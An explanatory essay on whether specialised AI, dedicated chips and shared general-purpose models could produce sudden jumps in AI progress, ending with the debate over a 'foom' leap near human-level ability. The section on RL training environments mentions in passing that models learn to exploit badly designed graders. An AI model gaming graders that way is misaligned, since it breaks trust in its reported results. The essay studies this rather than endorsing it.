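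Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. But they argue that a protein system will still gain from specialising in proteins, even as it needs less and less expert knowledge about them. That has held for proteins so far. In olympiad mathematics, specialising did not keep systems ahead of general ones for more than a year.

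The bet also assumes that somebody knows in advance which thousand tasks matter and has data for each. HAWK is a good counterexample because no large collection of broken signature schemes like it existed to train a narrow network on. The model also had to combine mathematics, programming and persistence on a problem that was new to everyone. The essay's claim about safety is also out of date. AI agents now keep a written record of their progress and work through plans in stages for hours, whereas the essay argues that a network with fixed weights can't carry out such plans because it has no memory of which steps it has finished.

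Goldfeder and colleagues judge systems by how fast they learn something new, and general-purpose models do better by that measure than the paper's examples suggest. A general-purpose model can write a working program that plays StarCraft, test it and improve it within an hour, while AlphaFold can't learn the game however long it has.

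## How much does hardware built for one task add?

A specialised system can also get ahead by using dedicated hardware, meaning chips designed for one kind of computation, one task or one model. Deep Blue used chips that could only search chess positions, and some chips built since 2025 can run only one language model.

### Why a dedicated chip is faster

A central processor (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, has to be able to run any program. It fetches each instruction, decodes it and finds the data before it calculates anything. Much of the chip's area and energy goes into this control work. A designer who knows the calculation in advance can leave out most of the control circuitry and use the space for arithmetic circuits.

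Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images on screens, are partly specialised. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares a CPU and a GPU from the mid-2010s. The GPU's clock ran at about a third of the CPU's speed, but the GPU did 3,584 calculations at once, compared with the CPU's 28, and could move nearly ten times as much data per second. According to Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, GPUs ran suitable scientific programs 5 to 34 times faster than CPUs, and an image-recognition neural network more than 35 times faster. GPUs are slower than CPUs on programs whose steps must run in order.

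Lower precision saves more space. A neural network usually still works well if designers round its weights. The area of a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one.

For language models, moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model has to read all its weights to produce each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read about 4,800 gigabytes a second from its memory, which sets a limit:

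tokens per second for one user = memory speed ÷ size of the weights = 4,800 ÷ 16 = 300

Nvidia reports about 230 tokens a second for one user of this model on an H200. Keeping the weights on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits removes the bottleneck, while adding more arithmetic circuits would barely help. A GPU can serve many users each time it reads the weights, so its total output is much higher than the figure for one user.

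Finally, if a weight will never change, a designer can replace the general multiplier with a circuit that multiplies by that one number, though the chip can then never run a different model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this saves about five sixths of the transistors for 4-bit weights.

### Chess positions and molecules

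Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Their circuits generated moves and scored positions directly, work that takes an ordinary processor thousands of instructions. The whole machine could search roughly 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, Stockfish searched about a third as many positions a second on ordinary processors and played far better, because programmers had found better ways to judge positions and to choose which moves to search.

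Anton, a machine from the New York laboratory D. E. Shaw Research, simulates how the atoms in a protein move. It calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. One millisecond of motion takes about 400 billion steps, and each step depends on the one before. Adding more ordinary computers soon stops helping, because communication between them takes up most of the time. Anton calculates the forces with fixed circuits and has very fast links between its 512 chips.

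The laboratory started the first Anton in 2008 and by 2010 had simulated a small protein for a millisecond, about a hundred times longer than earlier simulations of this kind. Many proteins fold or change shape within microseconds or milliseconds, so researchers could now watch events that earlier simulations had been too short to include. The laws of physics don't change, so new ideas did not make the design obsolete, and the laboratory has since built two more generations. But the hardware is still built for one method, simulating a protein's motion, and AlphaFold 2 made that unnecessary for researchers who wanted only the final shape.

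### Google's tensor processor

In 2013, Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, so it designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that can run only neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version. Its core is a grid of 65,536 8-bit multipliers that pass results directly to their neighbours, so the chip accesses memory less often.

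Google estimated that the performance gain from its TPU equalled seven years of Moore's law, according to Thompson and Spanuth. If chips double in performance every two years, that is about an elevenfold gain, close to the tenfold speed-up measured in other tests of the TPU. Outside experts estimated that the chip cost tens of millions of dollars to design, and Google said it saved more than that by not having to build extra data centres.

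The TPU has many more uses than Anton because it runs neural networks, which can be trained for almost any task. DeepMind used TPUs to train the specialised AlphaZero, and Google now trains its general-purpose Gemini models on later versions.

### Chips for one architecture or one model

Most language models are transformers, and the start-up Etched set out to build a chip that runs only those. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (June 2026) says that the first chips had come back from the factory and that customers were helping to validate the first racks. Converge Digest reported that production racks would ship that summer and listed Mamba, which isn't a standard transformer, among the models already running on them, so the hardware seems less specialized than Etched first planned. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes that the company had named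 no customers and released no outside test results, so its performance claims were still unconfirmed.

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, though users can adjust the model slightly with small add-on weights. The company's chatbot produced almost 16,000 tokens a second when heise online tried it for *AI inference cast in silicon*. That is about 70 times Nvidia's figure for the H200, but only about 8 times the 1,936 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured on hardware from Cerebras. The Cerebras hardware also keeps weights on the chip but can load new ones.

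These figures are speeds for a single user. One HC1 would not replace 70 GPUs, because each GPU can serve many people at once. The model is also small and dates from mid-2024. To fit it on the chip, Taalas rounded most of its weights to 3 bits. Bajic, who co-founded Taalas and runs it, admits in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this made the answers somewhat worse. He says the company spent $30 million on this first product and can turn a new model into a chip in two months. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The next chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters.

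The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) puts the price at about $2.9 billion, nearly half of which depends on conditions that Taalas must still meet. Three days later, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported that nobody outside AMD yet knew how it would combine the technology with its other products.

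Larger models are much harder to build into silicon. Liu and colleagues designed hardware for GPT-oss, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Giving every weight its own circuit would take more than 200 different sets of photomasks, the stencils that print circuits onto a chip, at a cost of about $6 billion. They found a cheaper way. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so many inputs share the same weight, and the chip can add those inputs before it multiplies:

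a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

A unit with 2,880 inputs then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The pattern of wires that carries each input to the right group stores the weights. Since most layers are the same on all 16 chips, the design cost falls to about $184 million, plus $44.3 million for each new set of weights.

Liu and colleagues estimate that this hardware would produce about 250,000 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as an Nvidia H100 GPU. They based the estimate on a detailed chip layout, but nobody has built the chips. They estimate a much smaller advantage in output per dollar over three years: 8.6-fold if the owner updates the weights every year, and 12.7-fold if the weights never change.

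### When a dedicated chip pays for itself

Thompson and Spanuth work out when a user should leave general-purpose chips. For the price of one dedicated chip, a user could buy a series of ordinary chips, each better than the last. The dedicated chip is the better choice if it does more work in total over the same period. It breaks even when

speed-up = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (k × N))

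Here g is the yearly improvement in ordinary chips, and T is the number of years over which the series of ordinary chips would cost as much as the dedicated chip. Users keep an ordinary chip for m years, F is the fixed cost of the dedicated design, k is the cost of making each chip, and N is the number made. Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and k at $50. The number of chips needed depends heavily on how fast ordinary chips improve:

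| Speed-up | Chips needed if ordinary chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Chips needed at 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

In the early 2000s, ordinary chips soon caught up with dedicated ones. Once progress in ordinary chips slowed, dedicated chips kept their advantage longer and became worthwhile for many more users. Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. At $11 a line, moving a 100,000-line program to a new kind of chip costs about $1 million.

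The model assumes that the user will still want the same calculation at the end of the period T. For a tenfold speed-up and 27,000 chips at the slower rate, T is about 46 years. That might suit a simulation based on fixed laws of physics, but no AI method has lasted nearly that long without major changes. To reduce T to five years, the user would need 400,000 chips. The speed-up would then need to be only about 1.2 times if ordinary chips improve by 8% a year, or about 3 times if they improve by 48%. When methods change quickly, making many chips matters more than making each one extremely fast.

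A simpler sum gives the same result. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on computing, and a dedicated chip that costs $50 million to design would cut that bill tenfold:

payback time = design cost ÷ yearly saving = 50 ÷ 18 = 2.8 years

If the company changes its algorithm after one year, it has recovered $18 million of the design cost and lost the other $32 million. A better chip wouldn't help much, because even one that cut the bill to zero would take two and a half years to pay back. But a company with a $200 million bill would recover the design cost in just over three months, and could afford a new chip every year.

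Improvements in models can also cancel the saving. By Artificial Analysis' figures, the cost of matching GPT-6 Astra fell nearly sevenfold in about two months, though the drop reflects OpenAI's prices as well as the computation needed. If OpenAI had started building Astra's weights into a chip on release day, and had worked as fast as Taalas says it can, most of an 8.6-fold advantage would have disappeared before the chip was ready.

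### The hardware lottery

Dedicated hardware also influences which methods researchers try. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named after cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Hooker argues that hardware can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything unusual.

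Neural networks are a plausible example. Researchers had worked on them since the 1950s but largely lost interest after the mid-1990s, when even modest networks needed more computation than they could get. GPUs, though not designed for neural networks, happened to suit the arithmetic. In 2012, a network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures in the ImageNet recognition contest, compared with 25.8% for the best program the year before. Thompson and Spanuth attribute most of the improvement to the hardware, although AlexNet also needed a very large set of labelled pictures. The winning error rate had fallen from about 28% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and at that pace it would have reached AlexNet's level roughly three years later than it did. One year's change is a poor basis for a trend, but the estimated gain is well short of a ten-year jump.

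The hardware lottery can make later progress more sudden. Suppose a new method needs a fifth of the computation of the usual one but runs 20 times less efficiently on existing chips. It is then four times slower, so few people use it. If somebody builds a suitable chip, the same method becomes five times faster than the usual one. Nobody could have seen this jump coming from benchmarks, because researchers would have had little reason to train a large model with the slower method.

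### Can a chip cause a discontinuity?

A gain in speed converts into years of progress like this:

years ahead = ln(speed-up) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

The table uses the fast and slow rates for ordinary chips from Thompson and Spanuth's model.

| Hardware | Gain | Years ahead at 48% a year | Years ahead at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton, against earlier simulations | About 100 times | 12 | 60 |
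| Google's first TPU | About 10 times | 6 | 30 |
| HC1, against an H200 GPU, one user | About 70 times | 11 | 55 |
| HC1, against Cerebras, one user | About 8 times | 5 | 27 |
| Liu and colleagues' design, speed | 5,555 times (estimate) | 22 | 112 |
| Liu and colleagues' design, output per dollar | 8.6 times (estimate) | 5 | 28 |

Dedicated hardware can produce a discontinuity of more than ten years in the speed of one calculation, and Anton probably did. The case is weaker for AI chips. The 8% rate describes CPUs, but a buyer of AI chips would otherwise use GPUs, which have improved much faster. HC1 should also be compared with Cerebras, the previous best, rather than with an ordinary GPU. Even by the estimates of HC1's designers, building in the weights gives only a modest gain in output per dollar.

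Faster hardware also need not make a model more capable. HC1 gives the same answers as a small 2024 model, but much sooner. A developer could use the extra speed to let a model reason for longer or make more attempts, but the gains from doing so usually shrink as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute per answer added 5 points on the ECI, a 70-fold speed-up would add about 9 points, or eight months of progress at the recent pace. A jump equal to ten years of progress would take 28 tenfold increases. Speed produces a sudden change in results mainly when a task has a threshold, such as the millisecond of simulated time that Anton reached or the time a robot has to react.

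### Specialised or general AI?

Dedicated hardware can benefit general-purpose models as well as specialised systems, because whether it pays for itself depends on how much computing the owner buys and how long the calculation stays the same. Chess chips and Anton each had a fixed calculation and an owner willing to pay for speed. Owners of general-purpose models buy a lot of computing, because one model can serve millions of people with different needs. The models' weights change every few months, but nearly all of them have used some form of transformer since 2017.

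Most AI hardware therefore fixes the common operations and leaves the weights free to change. Liu and colleagues put the energy savings of existing language-model chips at 4 to 20 times compared with CPUs, GPUs and other general-purpose AI chips. This is far less than the thousandfold saving they expect from fixing the weights, but the same chip can run later models. Specialised systems built from similar networks, such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold, benefit most from this hardware. Developers whose system needs an unusual calculation have to pay for their own chip, as D. E. Shaw Research did.

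Liu and colleagues argue that a general model makes an inflexible chip useful. Their hardware could run only one model, but that model could translate, write code and answer questions. This works best for steady, high-volume jobs that don't need the newest model. The chip can't help train the next model, because training has to change the weights.

Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, which bought Taalas, said in July 2026 that no single kind of chip suits every job. But she expected GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can run new models as they appear (reported by 권, 2026, in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

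## Who pays for specialised breakthroughs, and who for general systems?

Like a dedicated chip, both specialised systems and general-purpose models pay off for a company only with enough use. A specialised system usually costs less to develop and can start earning as soon as it works in one market. The developer of a general-purpose model has to spend far more before selling anything, but can spread that cost over every market where the model is useful.

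### One large bill or many small ones

Suppose a separate system for each market costs $50 million to build, while a general model costs $2 billion to train plus $10 million to adapt to each market.

| Markets served | Separate systems | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $2.01 billion |
| 10 | $500 million | $2.1 billion |
| 50 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 200 | $10 billion | $4 billion |

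The two approaches cost the same when

number of markets = shared cost ÷ (cost of a separate system − cost of adapting the model) = 2,000 ÷ (50 − 10) = 50

Once somebody has trained the general model, a company entering a new market can adapt it for $10 million, which is $40 million less than building a separate system. The separate system can still be worth building if it is cheaper to run. If the general model costs 1 cent per request and the specialised system costs a tenth of a cent, the company recovers the extra $40 million after about 4.4 billion requests. A service that a billion people use five times a day would reach that number in less than a day, while a tool that handles 10,000 requests a day would take more than 1,200 years.

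The choice also depends on how fast the general technology improves. Thompson and Spanuth compare computer chips with electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income, so Hamilton-Beach sold an $11.50 "home motor" that could drive several appliances. But powerful motors stayed expensive, and appliance makers ended up fitting a different motor for each job. Chips became more general instead. When the calculator maker Busicom asked Intel for new chips in 1969, Intel designed a processor that could run any program. General processors then improved so quickly that they soon overtook most specialised ones.

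General-purpose AI models have mostly developed the way the chips did. If a specialised system is twice as good as a general one and then stops improving, the general one catches up in 1.7 years if it improves by 50% a year. At 10% a year, it takes more than seven years.

### Advertising pays for its own specialists

Companies that sell advertising can easily afford specialised AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). At that rate, anything that raises Meta's advertising revenue by 1% is worth about $2.5 billion a year.

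Meta's main advertising model, GEM, learns from people's past activity which ads they are likely to respond to. Meta (2026) trains it on several thousand GPUs, a scale comparable to large language model training, and increased the training compute fourfold in 12 months. Software written for language models did not suit GEM because the activity histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, and padding them all to the same length could waste half the computation. Meta's engineers wrote their own low-level software, which helped double the share of the GPUs' theoretical computing power that training uses, to between 20% and 25%.

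Meta also designs its own chips. Recommendation models keep most of their parameters in huge lookup tables, which engineers have to divide among many chips, so the chips constantly exchange data. On a GPU, this communication uses the same circuits as the calculations, which can slow both. Meta (2026) gave its MTIA 300 chip separate circuits for communication. On one model running across 40 chips, communication was 3.9 times faster than on an equivalent group of GPUs. The overall gain must be smaller, and if communication took half the total time and could not overlap with calculation, training would run about 1.6 times faster.

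Meta (2026) reports that recent improvements to its models raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. These are the company's own figures, and each combines the effects of several changes. Gains like these may explain why progress in advertising tends to be gradual. Even a small improvement earns money immediately, so the company has no reason to wait for a large one.

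General-purpose models are starting to be used for ranking and recommendation. In March 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described language models for ranking as a bet on the future, according to Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’*. By July she was calling a new recommendation system based on a language model "a paradigm shift", as MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* reports. She was speaking to investors worried about AI spending, so the phrase is weak evidence of how much difference the new system has made. The system is also a language model adapted to one job, so it is hard to count as a success for either general or specialised systems.

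The chips are becoming more general too. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) explains that a chip often reaches production two years after its designers forecast what it will run, and the models may have changed by then. Meta therefore builds chips from reusable parts and aims to release a new one about every six months. It designed the MTIA 300 for recommendation models but is optimising the two chips planned for 2027 to run generative models, such as those behind chatbots.

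Advertising also pays for much of Meta's work on general-purpose AI. In October 2026 the company released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. A specialised system can therefore speed up progress in general-purpose AI just by making money.

### Drug discovery and self-driving cars pay late

A new drug earns nothing from patients until it passes clinical trials, and a driverless taxi must be safe before it can carry passengers. Specialised systems in these markets are slow to make money, so they need backers who can wait.

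Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to build on AlphaFold, raised $600 million in March 2025. Its 2024 agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis were worth up to about $3 billion, but only $82.5 million of that was guaranteed. The rest depended on the work reaching certain milestones. A sudden improvement in structure prediction may therefore take years to affect revenue.

General-purpose models are entering the work around drug discovery. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Benchling, a maker of laboratory software, on biology workflows. A general model that plans experiments and searches the literature can use a specialised structure predictor as a tool, so general models may increase demand for such predictors.

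Self-driving cars have needed far more money. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its Cruise subsidiary before it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, raised $16 billion in February 2026.

A large fleet of self-driving cars gives its owner an advantage that a general model can't easily match. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) points out that a thousand cars gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would take, and share the cost of training. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in a million hours of driving. A car that drives three hours a day would meet it about once in 900 years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it every three or four days. Once the developer has trained the system to handle it, every car can have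 the new software.

General-purpose models are becoming a starting point for specialised ones in self-driving too. In 2024, Waymo adapted Google's Gemini into EMMA, a model that plans a car's path from camera images. EMMA could process only a few images at a time, could not use the car's laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computation. A driving system has to react within a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in the car, which favours small models even if a large general one interprets the scene more accurately.

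### Drexler's case for many services

Drexler argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, so a customer who wants translation has little reason to pay for a system that can also do everything else. Companies and armies compete on the quality, reliability and cost of particular services, and he sees little commercial or military demand for a single agent with open-ended goals of its own. But he expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition to encourage people to build one anyway.

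He calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services". General ability would belong to a collection of bounded systems that together cover every task, and some would develop new systems whenever customers needed something new. Each system would have a limited job but could have broad knowledge, since a translation system works better if it knows a lot about the world.

Drexler also expects competition to keep systems focused, because a developer optimising a system for one task will remove anything that wastes computation on others. Separate parts are easier to test, and a customer can replace one part or compare rival versions.

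Critics object that developing so many systems would cost too much. Drexler answers that developers build new systems by combining existing parts, such as speech recognition and planning, and will increasingly automate development itself. If automation cut the cost of a separate system from $50 million to $15 million in the example at the start of this section, a general model would need 400 markets to break even instead of 50. The language models that wrote StarCraft programs within an hour are an early sign that specialised software can become very cheap, although those models were general-purpose.

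Drexler published his report in early 2019, before developers had shown how well one expensive language model could adapt to thousands of tasks. A general agent needs much less custom work because a user can often give it new instructions, whereas the owner of a specialised system may have to collect new data and retrain it.

That advantage grows when the task keeps changing. Suppose a specialised system costs $40 million more than adapting a general model but saves $10 million a year in running costs. Each time the task changes, updating the specialised system costs $18 million more than updating the general one. Over ten years,

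net gain from specialising = 100 − 40 − 18 × number of changes

Specialising makes money if the task changes three times or fewer, and loses money if it changes more often. Predicting whether someone will click on an ad is a fairly stable task, even though the ads change every day. An office assistant's work can change weekly as colleagues, software and company rules change.

Drexler could accept much of this, because his model allows for broad systems and for agents sold as services. The market so far fits a mixture of the two views, in which companies sell many bounded products but build a growing share of them on a few general-purpose models.

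Adapting a shared model for each market can make automation spread suddenly even if AI capability grows smoothly. A $30 million market can support a $10 million adaptation but not a separate $50 million system. If every market needed its own system, each would get AI when its budget allowed, whereas one release of a shared model can make hundreds of small markets worth entering at about the same time.

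### Buying general ability one industry at a time

Developers of general-purpose models also spend money on particular industries. They buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for example, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region, which an automatic grader then scores.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers about this market:

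| Purchase | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |

Exclusive rights to training tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. Most sellers can therefore earn more by selling the same tasks to many developers, if enough of them want those tasks. This helps rival developers gain the same skills at about the same time, so a lead in one industry may not last long.

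Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the venture capital firm Wing, estimated Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected developers' total spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $50 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $250 million. Either amount is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

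Developers began with training tasks in mathematics and coding. Demand is now growing quickly for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One person Barber and Denain interviewed thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and the founder of an environment start-up said these tasks don't improve other abilities as much. This supports the "contingent" explanation of general ability, in which each skill needs its own work. But buyers also want tasks that draw on common skills, so they evidently expect some of the training to carry over.

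If training on one kind of task does little to improve performance on others, a general-purpose model may advance as a collection of specialised skills that its developer pays for separately. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes the problem as covering every workplace, application and task in the economy. That may be affordable, at least for computer work. A thousand tasks for each of a thousand occupations, at $1,000 a task, would cost $1 billion. Barber and Denain quote an estimate of $2,400 in compute to train on each task, which would add $2.4 billion. Quality is a bigger constraint than price, because models learn to exploit badly designed graders and it is difficult to supervise large numbers of task writers.

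The training is gradual. If a model fails every attempt at a task, or succeeds every time, it learns nothing from comparing the attempts. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping tasks once the success rate reaches about 70%. As the model masters easier tasks, it begins to succeed at harder ones. The developer can watch this happen over weeks, but the public sees only the released model, whose score may be far above its predecessor's.

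Concentrated spending can widen the gaps between abilities. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on each of eight abilities, and every doubling of an ability's budget adds 5 points to its yearly gain. The developer then moves half the budget of seven abilities to the eighth, which now gets $45 million. The eighth ability's yearly gain rises by about 11 points, while each of the others' falls by 5. Anyone watching the eighth ability would see a jump, even though the average gain across all eight falls by 3 points.

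The order in which abilities improve therefore depends partly on what customers will pay for and what a grader can measure. AI may suddenly improve at valuable, easily checked work years before it improves at work that is just as easy to learn but less profitable. To predict such a jump, a forecaster has to know what someone is about to pay for, as with the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun.

### What a funding squeeze would do

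Both kinds of AI now depend on very large investments. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an S&P Global forecast that technology companies' infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

The biggest spenders may soon be unable to pay for all of this from their own income. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was on course to exceed cash from their operations by the end of 2026. Most of them had already turned to outside financing or were considering it. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Before Meta published those figures, Melissa Otto of S&P Global said investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would produce returns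 for shareholders. According to MediaPost, Meta's shares fell sharply in July after its earnings per share missed expectations, but rose more than 5% after the October results.

If money became scarce, developers would probably delay the largest training runs first, because those cost the most. Data centres already built would keep running, and training tasks for particular industries would remain relatively cheap, so a developer could postpone a much larger model and still pay for training in accounting or customer service. General-purpose models might then improve more slowly overall and more unevenly, with most of the gains in profitable skills.

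The effect of a funding squeeze on specialised systems would depend on who pays for them. Advertising systems pay for themselves, so Meta would have good reason to protect them even if it cut other AI spending. A start-up working on drugs or driverless cars has to keep raising money until its product sells. A squeeze could stop such a project just before it became useful, so the breakthrough would come later or from a richer competitor.

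Specialised systems that survived would face less competition if general-purpose models improved more slowly. If those models improved by 10% a year instead of 50%, the twofold lead described earlier would last more than seven years instead of less than two, and more companies would find a separate system worth building. Thompson and Spanuth describe how this can become a cycle in computer chips, where slower improvement drives customers to specialised products, which leaves less money to improve the general one. Users with large budgets move into a "fast lane" of custom technology, and everyone else stays in a "slow lane". In AI, the slow lane would contain the thousands of small markets that can afford to adapt a general-purpose model but not to build their own system.

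## Is a jump likely near human-level general ability?

General-purpose models may eventually match people at nearly all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for sudden leaps, has argued since 2008 that AI could pass quickly through the human range and far beyond it, perhaps within a single project. He debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and such a leap became known as "foom". Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the world in steps that people can see coming, argued against Yudkowsky's view in 2021.

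AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a jump near AGI. None persuaded its researchers that a jump is more likely there than in other technologies, where large jumps are very rare. They still consider the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree with them.

### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have built cities and spacecraft. In a 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky uses this gap in ability to estimate the returns to better thinking. He argues that if each improvement to the brain had brought much less than the one before, evolution should have stalled well short of humans. Because a modest enlargement and some rewiring were enough to produce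 human intelligence, he expects AI developers to find large gains near that level too.

AI Impacts replies that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and that by this standard it is unclear whether humans were far ahead of earlier hominids. AI developers aim directly at technical skill, so they should be able to build the equivalent of a chimpanzee-sized brain that does human-like work somewhat worse than people do before they reach human level. Christiano argues much the same. Yudkowsky could answer that if evolution produced engineers without selecting for engineering, general ability may be easy to reach by accident.

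Human success may also owe more to groups than to individuals. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. The total levels off at

knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 − share passed on)

If each generation discovers 1 unit of knowledge, a species that passes on half of what it knows ends up with 2 units. At 90% it has 10 units, and at 99% it has 100. A small improvement in learning from others could therefore explain an enormous difference in technology, even if individuals were hardly any cleverer. Language models start with much of this accumulated knowledge because they train on what people have written. If this is the threshold that separated humans from apes, AI has largely crossed it already. Adding to human knowledge without human help would be a different threshold, and we can learn little about it from comparing humans with apes.

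A related argument is that if larger brains explain most of humans' lead over other animals, more computing power might bring disproportionate gains in AI. But developers would then buy a great deal of computing power long before they reached human level, as they have been doing for a decade. AI Impacts concludes that extra hardware would cause a jump only if the chance to profit from it appeared suddenly.

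### One simple algorithm

People sometimes find a simple and valuable invention in a single step, and intelligence might be such an invention. It evolved fairly quickly, and a program that has mastered Go may already perform most of the mental operations that other intellectual work requires. On this view, whoever finds the missing idea could go from a mediocre system to an excellent one.

Some ideas in computer science have very large effects. A simple way to sort a list is to insert each item into its place among the items already sorted, which takes about n²/4 comparisons for n items. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes about n × log₂ n.

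| Items to sort | Comparisons, simple method | Comparisons, merge sort | Advantage of merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 33 | None |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 25 times |
| 1,000,000 | 250 billion | 20 million | 12,500 times |

John von Neumann wrote a merge sort in 1945, when computers could hold so few numbers that the algorithm made little difference. Its advantage over simpler sorting methods grew as computers gained memory. If nobody had thought of it until 2000, the whole advantage would have arrived at once. So the argument that a single algorithm could cause a jump is most worrying if researchers find the missing idea late, when they already have plenty of hardware to run it on.

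AI Impacts points out that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things, so intelligence would have to be unusual even among simple inventions for a jump to be likely. Researchers may also have already found the key idea. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the right algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments.

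The arrival of reasoning models is a partial test of whether one new idea could cause such a jump. Training models to reason in writing was probably the most important new idea since 2023, and it came when developers already had huge amounts of computing power. It put the ECI frontier sixteen months ahead of the earlier trend. That is a large effect for one idea, but far too small to take a mediocre system past human level in everything.

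### Generality as a threshold

Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence works across many more fields than an animal's. He gives the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and design something new. If an AI system acquired this generality, it might become useful in thousands of fields at about the same time.

The argument for a jump depends on generality arriving fairly complete. Half a word processor is useless to a writer, and AGI might similarly have a long series of useless precursors before one works. AI Impacts calls this "starting high", and doubts that an important trait can do so without also raising some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Humans are also evidence that weaker general intelligences can exist and be useful, since an ideal AGI would be far more capable than any person.

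Language models have since provided more direct evidence, because their generality came early in a weak form and then improved. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt tasks as different as translation, arithmetic and poetry, but it did many of them badly. There could still be a threshold for finishing a whole job without a person, because one weak skill can hold back a system that is excellent at the rest.

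Even if human level is not a natural threshold for AI capability, it might be an economic one. People do most of the world's mental work, so a system slightly better than people could be worth far more than one slightly worse. But people and their tasks vary a great deal. A system that outperforms a junior accountant may still do worse than a senior one, and may beat both at some parts of the job. AI Impacts would take this argument more seriously if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow, but in Go, at least, programs took about thirty years to cross it.

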